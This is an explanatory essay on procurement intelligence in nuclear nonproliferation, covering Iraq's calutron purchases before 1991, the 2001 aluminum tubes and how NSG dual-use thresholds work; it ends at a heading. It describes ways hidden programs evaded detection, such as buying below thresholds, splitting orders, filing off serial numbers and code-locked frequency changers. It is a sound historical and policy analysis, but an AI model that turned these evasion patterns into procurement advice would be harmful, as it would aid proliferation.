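# Procurement Intelligence in Nuclear Nonproliferation, Iraq's Aluminum Tubes and the Search for Hidden AI Compute

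## What does a hidden bomb program have to buy?

Procurement intelligence is the practice of inferring a hidden activity from attempts to buy equipment, materials or services. Governments have used it most against secret nuclear weapons programs, because a country starting from little can't make everything a bomb requires and has to buy some of it abroad. Purchases helped expose the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, and with it Libya's attempt at a bomb. They also misled the United States about Iraq in 2002. More recently, analysts have begun to trace advanced AI chips in a similar way to look for large, undeclared stocks of computing power.

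The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, concentrates on sites that governments have declared to it. Around 2022, it counted about 275 inspectors regularly in the field and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, its system of checks. Inspectors don't routinely visit secret plants, so somebody has to find those plants first by other means, such as evidence of purchases. In *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods*, Leonard Spector (2016) argues that illicit buying is often an early sign of a clandestine program. A program has to order parts before there is a finished plant to photograph.

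### Where the evidence comes from

Some procurement intelligence comes from export license applications, in which a company that wants to sell a sensitive good abroad tells its own government what the good is, who is buying it and the claimed use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), or NSG, is a group of supplier states that agrees common rules for nuclear exports. In 1992 it set up a system under which members tell one another when they refuse to export a dual-use item, meaning a good with both ordinary uses and a use in a weapons program. Another member is then supposed to consult the refusing state before approving the same sale. A buyer who is refused in one country and tries another therefore leaves a record in both, provided the exporters apply for licenses.

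Customs records also cover goods that needed no license, though only as the shipper described them. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a study of Indian and Pakistani nuclear buying by a Washington nonprofit that works from public data, identifies 222 companies that had contracted with nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, 86 of them with more than one such facility. It also finds that Pakistani buyers, who face tighter export restrictions, tend to route goods through third countries. Of the 33 top suppliers to Pakistan's known procurement companies, 34 percent were in mainland China and 18 percent in Hong Kong. C4ADS had an advantage, because neither India nor Pakistan hides that it has the bomb, and working outward from a known buyer is much easier than noticing an unknown one.

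Suppliers can raise the alarm, and a manufacturer may be the only party that knows the product well enough to find an order strange. Intelligence services intercept orders and related messages, which can reveal attempts that never led to a shipment. Seized cargo gives analysts the item itself to examine. After a seizure overseas, American agencies obtained samples of the aluminum tubes that Iraq was ordering in 2001, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the official inquiry into what American intelligence got wrong about Iraq. The agencies could identify the tubes from the samples but could not determine their intended use.

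An informant may know what a purchase is for, which a customs form won't show. The WMD Commission credits the penetration of the Khan network with "invaluable intelligence" on Libya's nuclear work. Inside information can also be wrong. In 2002 American agencies had a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. They withdrew it months later, when the documents behind it turned out to be forgeries.

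### Two routes to weapons material

Most of the bomb program purchases that outsiders could notice go toward making the nuclear explosive material, not building the weapon around it. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a small laboratory can do the final work on a weapon, whereas producing the material takes large infrastructure or gives off detectable emissions. There are two established ways to produce the material. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that then served the US Congress, calls them the uranium route and the plutonium route in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

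Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and weapons builders generally want about 90 percent. Raising that share, called enrichment, is hard because the two forms are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than one percent. Any method has to exploit that tiny difference many times over or with very large equipment.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it. Operators feed a gaseous uranium compound into the rotor, a thin-walled tube that turns at very high speed inside a casing. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its product on to others. This repetition matters to anyone watching purchases, because the plant needs many copies of the same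 demanding part. The rotor must be light and very strong, since a weaker tube would fly apart, and this limits the choice of materials considerably.

A calutron instead separates uranium isotopes with a magnet, a method called electromagnetic isotope separation. It sends charged uranium atoms through a vacuum chamber in a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms a little more, so collectors can catch the two isotopes in slightly different places. The United States enriched uranium this way during the Second World War. Calutrons need no fast-spinning parts, so someone looking for purchases of rotor materials would miss them.

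Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a program has to make it in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over the following days. Operators then remove the highly radioactive spent fuel and reprocess it, which means dissolving it behind thick shielding and extracting the plutonium chemically. A program can skip enrichment if its reactor runs on natural uranium, but in practice such a reactor needs a large quantity of heavy water or very pure graphite, which slow neutrons without absorbing many.

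### The shopping list

Each kind of plant needs some goods that hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants and others that many people want.

| Plant | Goods with few uses outside nuclear work | Goods with common civil or military uses |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Finished rotors and complete machines; uranium hexafluoride, the gas they process | High-strength aluminum, special steel and carbon fiber (aircraft, rockets); magnets, balancing machines and machine tools (general engineering); pressure gauges, corrosion-resistant pumps and valves (chemical plants) |
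| Calutrons | Purpose-built sources and collectors for uranium | Large electromagnets, copper, high-voltage power supplies, vacuum pumps (electrical industry, physics laboratories) |
| Reactor | Uranium fuel, heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite | Water pumps, heat exchangers, pipe, cement (power stations, factories, buildings) |
| Reprocessing | Equipment made for cutting up and dissolving spent fuel | Steel tanks, acids and solvents (chemical industry); shielded windows and remote-handling arms (medical isotope laboratories) |

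Export rules follow roughly the same division. Spector describes three classes: equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, dual-use goods that need a license, and dual-use goods that need no license for most destinations because they fall below a control parameter, the measurable value (such as strength) above which the license requirement starts. He thinks the NSG's members have done well at keeping the first class away from states of concern. Iran and North Korea therefore turned to the other two, buying aluminum, steel and carbon fiber for centrifuges, along with pressure transducers, pumps, valves and special lubricants.

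This success makes procurement evidence harder to interpret. An order for a finished centrifuge leaves little doubt about its purpose. But as supplier states tighten their control of goods with only one purpose, more of the remaining orders are for goods with several, and analysts have to rely more on quantity, specification, price and the identity of the buyer.

### Why there is a trail, and how it goes missing

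Buying a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant would be simpler than buying its parts, but states had little success at it over two decades, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a review of smuggling cases. They sought parts, drawings and materials piece by piece instead. That takes agents, training, middlemen, offshore companies, bank accounts that can issue letters of credit, and a way to ship things, and somebody might notice any of these. But splitting one suspicious order into hundreds of small ones makes each order look less like part of a bomb program.

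Buyers for a hidden bomb program disguise their purchases, which makes them harder to detect, but the goods still cross borders and someone still pays for them. When Iran was starting its program in the 1990s, it set up front companies, placed orders under the name of university research and sent components through third countries, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)*. Erin Dumbacher of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, points out that such buyers still use the legal systems of trade, finance and transport, and leave traces there. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies now look for those traces by running pattern-recognition software over trade flows, financial logs and shipping data.

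More serious are the cases where the telling purchase never takes place, or takes place and is too dull to look at.

A program can make the sensitive parts at home. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) created its dual-use list partly because its members learned in the early 1990s that a state had done this. The state had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had bought dual-use goods that the rules did not yet cover and used them to build items that the rules did cover. The NSG does not name the state, but the description fits Iraq. Home manufacture rarely removes the procurement trail completely, but it moves the trail upstream from the rotor to the metal and the machine tool, which have many more innocent buyers. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machining to move it further, since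 workshops with these tools need fewer conspicuous facilities and fewer controlled imports.

Another state can also supply the program directly. Spector gives the example of North Korea, whose exports supported the construction of the al-Kibar reactor in Syria from 2001 to 2007. When the seller is a government and both sides want the deal kept secret, there is no license application, no manufacturer who might get suspicious and alert the authorities, and no reason to expect honest customs papers.

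Some goods are too ordinary to reveal a bomb program. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that steps relying on widely available equipment are poor candidates for export control. They are also poor candidates for detection, for much the same reason. Builders everywhere buy cement, for example, so a purchase of it isn't suspicious. A program that imported only such goods, and made the difficult parts itself or got them from a friendly government, might buy a great deal and still reveal almost nothing to an outside observer.

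### Two ways to be wrong

Analysts who study purchases can infer a bomb program that doesn't exist or miss a real one. American intelligence made both mistakes with Iraq, about twelve years apart.

Four American agencies come up repeatedly in these cases. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects secrets, mostly through human sources, and writes analysis for policymakers that draws on every kind of source. The Department of Energy has an intelligence office and is the government's main source of nuclear expertise. The State Department has its own analysts in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) specializes in conventional weapons, including rockets.

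In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies raised a false alarm in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgment. Most of them held that Iraq's pursuit of high-strength aluminum tubes was "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991, and that a conventional rocket program best explained the tubes. The purchases were real, but the agencies misjudged their purpose. How strongly an order suggests a bomb program depends on how much more likely a bomb program is to place it than an innocent buyer is.

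Analysts who correctly identify what a purchase is for can still misjudge whether the buyer is able to use it. The WMD Commission found that intelligence agencies had accurately judged what nuclear equipment Libya had acquired but had done less well at judging what Libya could do with it. The commission complained that some analysts treated buying equipment as equivalent to having the technical ability to use it. A government with money but poor engineers can make alarming purchases of centrifuge parts and still be far from having a working plant.

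American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War, and that mistake contributed to the later false alarm over the aluminum tubes. In November 1990 they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, and they judged from this that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been working on a wide range of enrichment methods and had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone had expected. In 2002, while the tubes were under debate and signs of other dual-use orders were coming in, analysts worried about another surprise like the one in 1991.

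## Why did purchases not expose Iraq's enrichment magnets before 1991?

The largest thing American analysts missed in Iraq was its work on calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq spent about nine years on them and bought thousands of tonnes of metal for them in Europe. Foreign companies cast the iron, made the copper conductor and built the buildings. As far as the public record shows, none of this led an outside government to discover the program.

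### What Iraq was building

Iraq had earlier placed its hopes in Osirak, a reactor it bought from France. Israeli aircraft bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors who later uncovered the calutrons, reports that Iraqi officials blamed this raid for the decision to enrich uranium in secret. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), the program's leader, the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. Iraq had an interest in giving this account, and Albright also notes that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before the raid.

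Iraq chose calutrons partly because the purchases would reveal little. Its evaluation of late 1981 ranked them first because the method was well documented in open literature, the large static equipment suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning rotors, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Davis and Kay were told that Iraq gave up on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention.

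The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq designed it for 90 calutrons, with 70 large ones to enrich the uranium partway and 20 smaller ones to bring it to weapons grade. It was meant to produce about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Iraq also built a copy at Ash Sharqat, farther north, as a second source or a replacement if Tarmiya was destroyed.

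When the bombing began in January 1991, eight calutrons were running at Tarmiya and workers were assembling 17 more. Iraq declared about 600 grams of product, enriched to an average of only 4 percent. Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. The IAEA judged in *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) that a device using Iraq's own enriched uranium would not have been ready before late 1992. But Albright thinks problems with the machines made full output unlikely for many years. The early pace supports his view, since Iraq began installing calutrons in January 1990 at about one a month, and at that rate the 70 large ones would have taken until late 1995. With 17 in assembly, though, the pace was evidently picking up.

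### Who saw the purchases

The fullest account of the purchases is exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*, which relies a good deal on what Iraqi officials said after the war. There is also evidence from a supplier about the magnet iron.

Tarmiya needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, and Iraq had no foundry that could make it to the required standard until June 1990. In the meantime, Iraq bought over 5,600 tonnes for the whole calutron program from six European companies. The report of the IAEA's eighth inspection (IAEA, 1991) describes one pair of orders. An Iraqi state electrical enterprise ordered six large pieces from a west European foundry. At about the same time, another European company, which turned out to be an intermediary, ordered 28 pieces. Six of these had the same specifications as the Iraqi order, and another twelve were halves of the same shape. The foundry sent this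 iron to a German seaport, and it went from there to Iraq.

The foundry made only rough iron castings, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining. The IAEA concluded that the foundry may have known Iraq was the customer, but that the castings gave "no clue" to their use. However, two apparently separate customers wanted the same unusual shape at once. From this the foundry might have inferred that someone was hiding a buyer, but not why.

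Iraq's copper orders were more revealing. Between 1983 and 1990 the Finnish firm Outokumpu supplied about 800 tonnes of hollow, high-conductivity copper conductor for magnet coils, which Iraq couldn't make itself. Iraqi officials later said the orders had worried them because the product was so specialized, but Outokumpu doesn't appear to have voiced any suspicion. No country explicitly controlled these goods in the 1980s, so the company didn't have to apply for an export license and officials had no reason to ask about the sales.

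Iraq handled the power supplies more carefully. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage units, and few companies make them, so a large order would have stood out. Iraq bought about 40, in small lots from seven companies in four countries, and copied some of them. Universal Voltronics, in the United States, agreed in December 1988 to supply six units, with training and spare parts, for about $1 million. The Iraqi buyer certified that they were for radio-frequency equipment and high-voltage testing, and Voltronics accepted this because the general specifications fitted those uses. But five of the six had the voltage stability that calutrons require, which an engineer looking for calutrons might have noticed.

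Iraq bought other goods abroad instead of making them. Its experts said they could have built the vacuum pumps, but they were able to buy enough in Germany, Switzerland and Japan without raising suspicion. For the parts that collect the separated uranium, Iraq bought graphite just below nuclear grade, which needed no export permit.

A Yugoslav state company designed and built Tarmiya from 1986 under a contract worth over $100 million. It saw more of the site than any other supplier but understood very little of it. Iraq said Tarmiya would be a factory for heavy military equipment, with big machine tools that used a lot of electricity. The Yugoslavs noticed that their Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else, and guessed that another company, probably a west European one, was supplying the technology. They never saw a calutron because they lost access to each group of buildings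 once they had handed it over.

### A question about a magnet at CERN

The earliest known clue came from a question about design, before Iraq had bought any of this. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) describes what André Gsponer heard in the spring of 1979, when he was a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. His colleague Klaus Freudenreich, who was in charge of a large magnet of unusual design, told him that an Iraqi engineer had come asking for all sorts of details about how it was built. The engineer said that Jaffar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN, had sent him, and that Iraq might use such a magnet to store energy.

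This made little sense, because storing energy in a magnet requires a superconducting one, and the CERN magnet was ordinary. Gsponer knew how the United States had arranged its calutrons during the Second World War. He saw that each of the magnet's six gaps between iron wedges could hold a calutron tank, with very little iron wasted. He concluded that Iraq was probably studying a calutron plant.

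He included a sentence about Iraq's interest in large magnets in a draft paper for the 1980 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and showed the draft to several scientists and disarmament researchers. He then cut the whole chapter on enrichment because he had no reference to cite and no standing in the field. He also feared that naming Iraq could endanger him and his former colleagues, since saboteurs had recently attacked Iraq's nuclear suppliers. The conference delegations received the shortened version. Three journals rejected it, and the story of the visit became public only in 1995.

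Gsponer and Hurni take the visit as proof that Iraq's calutron work began before the Osirak raid. The visit is good evidence of interest, but one conversation can't show how far the work had gone, and Jaffar eventually chose a different magnet design. Gsponer himself didn't hold firmly to his conclusion. When he heard claims in 1990 that Iraq was working on a bomb, he assumed it could not have made much progress, because people would have known about it long before.

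### Why nobody was looking for calutrons

Gsponer's doubt was common. The United States declassified its calutron data in two stages, starting in 1949 and 1955, because it believed no country would use the method to make bomb quantities of uranium. Iraqis could read much of the data in libraries, and copying a report left no customs record. ISIS's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* quotes Khidhir Hamza, a former senior Iraqi nuclear official, on a man who used a student's identity card to enter a library and copied about 300 reports, including some on magnets, ion sources and vacuum technology.

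Experts had reasons to dismiss the calutron, which one respected review of enrichment called "no longer a viable process". A calutron handles very little uranium at a time and has to stop between batches. Gsponer and Hurni estimated that a plant producing 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would need over a thousand machines for the first stage alone. Analysts also assumed that such a plant would be very hard to conceal.

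Davis and Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. They think the experts failed to allow for modern electronics and computer-controlled manufacturing, which cut the time lost between batches. The sceptics were partly right, since Iraq designed its machines to be available 55 percent of the time and one that Davis and Kay describe was available only 15 to 25 percent of the time. But a government that wants a bomb and has cheap electricity may not care much about efficiency.

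Western agencies were watching Iraq's nuclear purchases in those years. David Albright and Mark Hibbs, quoted by Gsponer and Hurni, wrote in 1992 that the agencies knew Iraq was trying to enrich uranium but concentrated on its gas centrifuge work and missed the calutrons completely. Centrifuge equipment is easier to recognize than calutron equipment. Iraq had bought a machine for forming metal tubes, with tooling made for the purpose, and a welder with a special fixture to hold a rotor. The IAEA judged that the makers of such equipment must have known what it was for, or could reasonably have worked it out.

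Jon Jennekens, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, described a similar case involving timing devices for a weapon. He said that American and British authorities ran a sting operation against Iraqis who were trying to import very precise ones through Britain, and made arrests. He complained that nobody told the IAEA's secretariat.

### The estimate of November 1990

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission, they based this estimate on their failure to detect a coordinated program. They were looking mainly for centrifuges, so that failure was weak evidence about whether Iraq had calutrons. It would have been a good reason to relax if the agencies had been almost certain to notice any large program.

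The estimate also missed a crash program that no purchase could have revealed. In mid-August 1990 Iraq's leaders had ordered that program to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel already in the country under IAEA safeguards and make a bomb from it within six months. The work fell behind, and Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to finish an explosive device before the summer of 1991 or the end of that year.

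In July, after the war, a comment piece in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said knowledgeable people now believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of the year if there had been no war. The IAEA put the date for a device made with Iraq's own uranium at late 1992, which suggests that outside opinion had gone from underestimating Iraq's progress to overestimating it.

### How the calutrons came to light

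During the war, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and analysts judged the site important more because of this reaction than because of anything they had known beforehand. Heavy raids on Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat followed.

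The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and admit inspectors. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, denied that it had any material usable in nuclear weapons. The first inspection team went to Tarmiya in May. It ruled out centrifuges and missiles, and found a hall with more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers beside it, which was consistent with calutrons. During that visit, an Iraqi defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge calutron project, which made the evidence much easier to interpret.

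Observers had meanwhile seen Iraqis burying, digging up and moving large circular objects that looked like parts of magnets. Inspectors tried to see this equipment at a military site on 23 June. Guards kept them out for three days, and the site was empty when they got in. On 28 June they arrived without notice at a transport compound at Fallujah, and Iraqi guards again refused them entry. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it, and the Iraqis fired on them. Under heavy pressure from the UN, Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had pursued centrifuge, chemical and electromagnetic enrichment.

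Environmental samples taken at and near Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, repeatedly showed uranium enriched to 93 percent, far above anything Iraq had declared making. Iraq denied producing any and suggested that a disgruntled citizen had tampered with the samples. The IAEA thought this highly unlikely, and in November 1991 it was still investigating.

Inspectors used purchase records at the end, once they knew what they were looking at. The foundry's management gave the IAEA a drawing of the rough iron pieces, and inspectors compared it with the finished magnets in Iraq. Iraq had tried hard to prevent such tracing by removing manufacturers' name tags and filing off serial numbers.

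Gsponer and Hurni doubt that any of this was news to Western intelligence. They find it hard to believe that agencies missed a program with 10,000 or more staff, and they point out that President Bush had warned before the war that an Iraqi bomb was near. But the evidence of centrifuges and timing devices could have supported that warning even if agencies knew nothing about calutrons. If war planners had known what Tarmiya was, they would probably not have left the attack on it to a diverted plane.

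### Would better tracking have caught it?

Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have alerted intelligence agencies. The orders look much stranger together than they did one at a time. A laboratory might want a large magnet or a few stable power supplies, but it is hard to think of an ordinary Iraqi project that needed thousands of tonnes of magnet iron, 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor and a large stock of vacuum pumps.

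Nobody had a complete list of Iraq's purchases. The suppliers that exportcontrols.info names were in at least twelve countries, and Iraq spread the buying across state enterprises and foreign intermediaries. The NSG's later system for sharing notices of refused exports would not have helped by itself, because most of these goods needed no license and so there were no refusals to share. To assemble a complete list, someone would have had to pool ordinary sales and customs records for uncontrolled goods, under whatever description the shipper had given.

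The copper is the strongest case for tracking purchases, because one company supplied it for seven years and Iraq had no substitute. Questions from the Finnish government might have badly slowed work at Tarmiya or forced Iraq into riskier purchases. Questions about pumps would have had less effect, because Iraq believed it could make its own.

Someone would also have needed to think of calutrons. Gsponer did so from one conversation because he knew what the wartime machines looked like. An analyst who had perfect trade data but did not think of calutrons might well have assumed the iron was for the electrical industry, since a state electrical enterprise was the named buyer of some of it.

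Even if the purchases had raised suspicion, someone would have had to act on it. The IAEA could call for a special inspection but had never done so, and no member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq. The agency's directors also had a policy of keeping away from intelligence agencies. The United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran, and Albright, in a 1993 article quoted by Gsponer and Hurni, says Western governments did not aggressively pursue the leads they already had. Closer attention to the copper would probably have shown by the late 1980s that Iraq was building large magnets in quantity, but governments did so little about the much plainer centrifuge purchases that it is doubtful they would have done more about magnets.

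## How do export-control lists decide which purchases count?

Outokumpu could sell Iraq copper conductor for seven years without a license because no government had put such conductor on a control list. The main lists for nuclear goods come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its list of dual-use goods mostly sets figures for properties such as strength, diameter or frequency, which a customs officer can measure, unlike the buyer's intent.

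### From one list to two

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover the material involved. The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning. In 1974 this group, the Zangger Committee, published what became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official texts from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes the committee's history.

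India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to tighten the conditions on nuclear sales. The meetings included France, an important supplier that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published guidelines and its own trigger list in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. The group tells its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

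The Nuclear Suppliers Group revived in large part because of the discovery that Iraq had made controlled equipment out of uncontrolled goods. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group added a list of dual-use goods. The first version had some 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* by VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on treaty verification.

The IAEA publishes both lists as INFCIRC/254, with the trigger list in Part 1 and the dual-use list in Part 2. The latest revisions came out on 21 April 2026.

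The trigger list covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Its entries are illustrative, so a purpose-built centrifuge part can count even if the list doesn't name it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require the buyer's government to formally promise that the goods won't contribute to a nuclear explosive. Since 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons has also had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

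The dual-use list is meant to be definitive, so that a good either fits a description or doesn't. The drafters try to include only goods that matter to a weapons program and that governments can realistically control. The conditions are lighter too. The buyer states where and how it will use the item, and promises that neither the item nor a copy of it will go to a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. The exporting government then weighs the risk, considering, among other things, whether the stated use suits the good and the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing.

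Goods that require a license can still be exported. The group reports that its members have refused listed goods to few treaty members, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programs. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government has to write them into national law. The South African government, for example, copied the entire March 2000 edition of the dual-use list into a schedule of controlled goods.

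Control lists often add items after a program has shown the need for them. The Zangger Committee added detailed entries for electromagnetic separation equipment, the method calutrons use, in April 1994, almost three years after inspectors exposed Iraq's calutrons. The NSG's dual-use list now has entries for high-voltage power supplies and electromagnetic separators, but its July 2023 edition has none for copper, so a sale like Outokumpu's might still need no license.

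### What an entry looks like

An entry on the dual-use list names a good and sets one or more control parameters. The table lists four entries that bear on centrifuges, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Their wording still appears to be current. The only change agreed in 2025 concerned a different item, and Britain's licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit, announced its next round of changes in *NTE 2025/06* (2025), which mentions none of the four.

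| Good | Control parameters | Mostly left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum alloys (2.C.1) | "Capable of" a tensile strength of 460 MPa or more at 20 °C, **and** in tubes or solid cylinders "with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm" | Ordinary construction alloys; narrow tube of any alloy |
| Maraging steel (2.C.11) | "Capable of" a tensile strength of 1950 MPa or more at 20 °C, unless "all linear dimensions are 75 mm or less" | Weaker grades; small parts |
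| Frequency changers (3.A.1) | Multiphase output of "40 VA or greater", **and** operation at "600 Hz or more", **and** frequency control "better (less) than 0.2%" | Ordinary motor drives for pumps, fans and conveyors |
| Flow-forming machines (1.B.1) | "Three or more rollers (active or guiding)", **and** able to take numerical or computer control; also mandrels for rotors of 75 to 650 mm inside diameter | Simple metal-spinning lathes |

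The drafters don't explain their figures in the text, but most of the reasons are fairly easy to work out. Tensile strength, measured in megapascals (MPa), is the pull per unit of cross-section that a material withstands before it breaks. Common structural aluminum breaks at roughly 300 MPa, well below the limit, while some aircraft alloys exceed it. The diameter condition then exempts much strong but narrow tube, such as the tubing in tent poles and ski poles. The 75 mm figure also appears in the entries for titanium tubes, carbon-fiber tubes and the mandrels used to form rotors, which suggests that the drafters had centrifuge rotors in mind.

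Toolmakers and rocket manufacturers use maraging steel, a very strong nickel steel. Steelmakers sell it in standard grades, and the export-control limit of 1950 MPa falls between two of them, so a toolmaker needs a license only if the weaker of the two isn't strong enough.

A frequency changer controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 Hz, and most factory motors use a frequency fairly close to that. Centrifuge motors need a much higher and very steady frequency, but so do some high-speed cutting machines, so the listed parameters can't distinguish centrifuge plants from machine shops. The entry covers a frequency changer inside a larger machine only if the changer would still meet those parameters once removed.

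A flow-forming machine uses rollers to press metal against a rotating form, called a mandrel, and stretch it into a thin, seamless tube. Manufacturers make both rocket casings and rotors this way. The number of rollers and the possibility of computer control indicate precision. The entry for mandrels is the most specific of the four because it refers to rotors. A machine's purpose is much more ambiguous without such a mandrel, and Iraq had bought a machine and purpose-made tooling together.

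### Running an 81 mm tube through the entry

The tubes Iraq was ordering in 2001 were made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy and temper, and had an outside diameter of 81 mm. The dual-use list current at the time, the March 2000 edition, had the same two aluminum thresholds as today's.

The item is an aluminum alloy tube, so the entry could apply. Its diameter is 81 mm, above the 75 mm threshold. Handbooks give its alloy, 7075-T6, a typical tensile strength of about 570 MPa, above the 460 MPa threshold. The tube meets both conditions, so an exporter in an NSG country needs a license.

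The control would still have applied if the supplier had shipped the tubes soft and left Iraq to harden them, because under a technical note "capable of" covers alloys before or after heat treatment. A 75 mm tube of the same metal would not have been controlled, because the diameter must be greater than 75 mm.

None of these steps depends on the intended use. The entry covers an 81 mm tube of 7075-T6 whether it is meant for a rocket body, a ship's mast or a centrifuge. An official considers the purpose later, when deciding whether to grant the license. The NSG's guidelines alone would not have required refusing a buyer with a believable rocket program and no history of seeking a bomb.

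Iraq was not such a buyer, and it had separate obligations to the United Nations. Security Council Resolution 1051 of 1996 required Iraq and the governments supplying it to notify inspectors of planned sales of listed dual-use goods, so that inspectors could track the goods to their destination. Buying the tubes in secret breached that duty, whatever their purpose. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the council that a 1991 resolution prohibited the attempted purchase, although his inspectors' analysis so far suggested the tubes were for rockets.

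A week later Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the council that the NSG controlled such tubes precisely because they could be used in centrifuges. He was right about the reason for the control, but the NSG had to write its list without knowing who would order the tubes, and rocket makers also want strong, wide aluminum tubes. The listing shows that a centrifuge builder might want the tubes, but it is almost no evidence about whether Iraq was building centrifuges.

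### Where to set the threshold

If the NSG lowered the aluminum strength limit to 300 MPa, much ordinary structural tube would need a license, and officials would spend their days reviewing purchases for masts and building frames, with hardly any chance of finding a bomb program. If it raised the limit to 600 MPa, there would be less paperwork, but the list would no longer cover Iraq's tubes. American controls on AI chips also use performance thresholds and involve a similar tradeoff.

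The group has to publish its thresholds so that exporters can follow them, but buyers for a hidden program can read them too. In a documented case of below-threshold buying, Iraq purchased graphite just short of nuclear grade for the collectors in its calutrons. Spector reports that Iran and North Korea later did something similar for their centrifuges.

The graphite case also shows that a threshold can suit one use and miss another. Regulators care about nuclear-grade graphite because impurities in a reactor's graphite absorb neutrons. Those impurities don't matter in a calutron collector, so Iraq lost little by buying the slightly less pure grade. In 2020 the Zangger Committee clarified that its trigger list excludes even nuclear-grade graphite if the buyer won't use it in a reactor. This spares makers of other graphite products from the controls, but it also means the list would not cover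 graphite ordered for a calutron.

The drafters have tried to make the gap below a threshold harder to exploit. A lathe or milling machine, for example, generally comes under control if it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometers. The builder of an uncontrolled model with a stated accuracy of 8 micrometers or better is supposed to reaffirm that figure every eighteen months. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to improve a machine while still selling it under an old specification.

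A manufacturer can export a powerful frequency changer without a hardware license by electronically limiting its speed to below the control threshold, then unlock it later with a code. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has responded by listing the unlocking software and codes. Under its general notes, governments should also not let a buyer get a controlled component by ordering a larger, uncontrolled machine that contains it, if the component is the main thing of value and the buyer can remove it.

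### The catch-all rule
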